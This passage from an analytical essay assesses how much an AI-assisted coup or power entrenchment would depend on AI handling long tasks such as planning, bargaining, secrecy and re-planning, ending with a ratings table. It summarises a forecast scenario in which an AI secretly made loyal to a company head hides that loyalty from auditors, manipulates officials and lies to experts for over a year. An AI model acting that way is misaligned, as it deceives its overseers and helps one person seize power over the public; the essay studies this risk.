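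What a general is told also has to agree with what everyone else is told. If one agent offers him the defence ministry and another offers it to his rival, both conversations will seem to go well until the two men learn of each other's offers. Someone has to keep track of all the promises and judge which ones people believe.

A general's answer is poor evidence too. He may say yes because he means it, because he is afraid to say no, or because he plans to report the conversation. The commanders in Moscow in 1991 didn't show which side they were on until the order came to prepare an assault.

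#### Reacting when the plan breaks

Many of the orders become wrong once the president appears on a video call or the deputies start climbing the fence. A planner who can revise one order every two minutes needs nearly seven hours to revise 200. South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law in 153 minutes, enough time for him to revise about 76. More planners would work faster, but they would have to agree with each other.

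An agent that sees only its own step can't help much when the plan changes, because it doesn't know about the change. In a test, an agent can recover by returning to an earlier point. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, raised success rates on long engineering tasks by saving both the agent's record and its surroundings, so that it could go back and try again with what it had learned. This wouldn't work in a coup, because nobody can restore a capital city to its state before the tanks arrived.

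### Must the AI be trusted with the whole thing?

All four tasks could stay with people. Plotters have always done them without AI, though about half of recorded coup attempts fail. The opposing view is that people and AI couldn't divide the work this way in a real AI-enabled takeover, because an AI that can take a country has to be highly capable and its user has to trust it across long tasks. In the online discussion of the Forethought report, one participant assumed that AI would have to be very capable before such a coup was possible. The doubt about whether a coup leader could have people supervise his AI came from the same discussion.

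The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI, gives a scenario in which this view is plainly right. In 2027 the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside, so he has an AI system make the company's later models secretly loyal to him. A government committee then takes charge of the company, but the AI it believes it controls already works for him. By the end of 2028 that AI is running much of the economy and shaping what people read, and a president close to him takes office. The company's head rules from behind the scenes without needing a military coup.

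This AI does nearly all the tasks that are hard to split into shorter ones. It hides its loyalty from auditors, talks ambitious committee members out of their own plans, and times the news so that the public gets used to the change. It has to keep lying consistently to experts for more than a year without being caught.

The scenario assumes that developers have solved alignment in time, that checking an AI's goals is still harder than setting them, and that one company is well ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project notes a tension between the first two assumptions, since it is hard to see how developers could give AI the right goals if they can't tell what goals it has. Its members put the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI doesn't take over by itself.

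They also point out that a loyal AI would look the same from outside as one that is using the would-be dictator, so he "may need to be unreasonably confident" to go ahead. This resembles the precondition argument, but it concerns what he believes, and unreasonable confidence is not rare among people who want to be dictators.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much power the would-be ruler starts with. The head of OpenBrain has no police, no ministries and no legal authority over anyone outside his company, so AI has to supply almost all of his power. A president who wants to entrench himself already has these things. He needs more labour and fewer people refusing his orders, and AI that carries out short orders can give him both.

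How long the AI must work without people also depends on how many people the ruler is willing to trust. The OpenBrain scenario needs only a few employees, who give the company's head access under a false pretext. The AI Futures Project considers whether a small group would do better, since it would have more ways to act and might leave fewer people to blow the whistle, but thinks powerful AI could largely remove the need for allies. A ruler who trusts nobody needs AI that can work for months without people to plan or check the work, though a dozen competent allies might make that unnecessary.

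Splitting long tasks into short ones could be less practical if the opponents also have AI. If the government's agents can revise a hundred orders in a minute, plotters who check everything by hand will be too slow, and they may have to trust AI with decisions they would rather make themselves. Splitting looks most practical when the opponents are no faster than the people doing the checking, or when the plotters are entrenching their power and nobody is in a hurry.

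### Ratings

| Task | Length of one unit | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: one complete plan | Days to weeks | Recoverable if someone finds the fault beforehand; otherwise able to end the attempt |
| Choosing the moment: one decision to act | Months or more, including the watching and waiting | Able to end the attempt |
| Keeping the plot secret until it begins | Months or more | Able to end the attempt |
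| Bargaining: one commander or official won over | Days to weeks, sometimes months | Able to end the attempt before or during a coup; usually recoverable during entrenchment |
| Reacting when the plan breaks: one change of plan | Minutes to hours | Able to end the attempt during a coup; recoverable during entrenchment |

The ratings for timing and secrecy apply to a coup or a self-coup. A ruler who entrenches himself through steps that look legal has less to hide, and if he times a referendum badly, he can often hold another later.

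Unlike the other tasks, reacting to a broken plan involves changes that each take only minutes or hours, well within the time horizons of current agents. It is hard because the person or machine making the change has to know so much about everything else that is going on.
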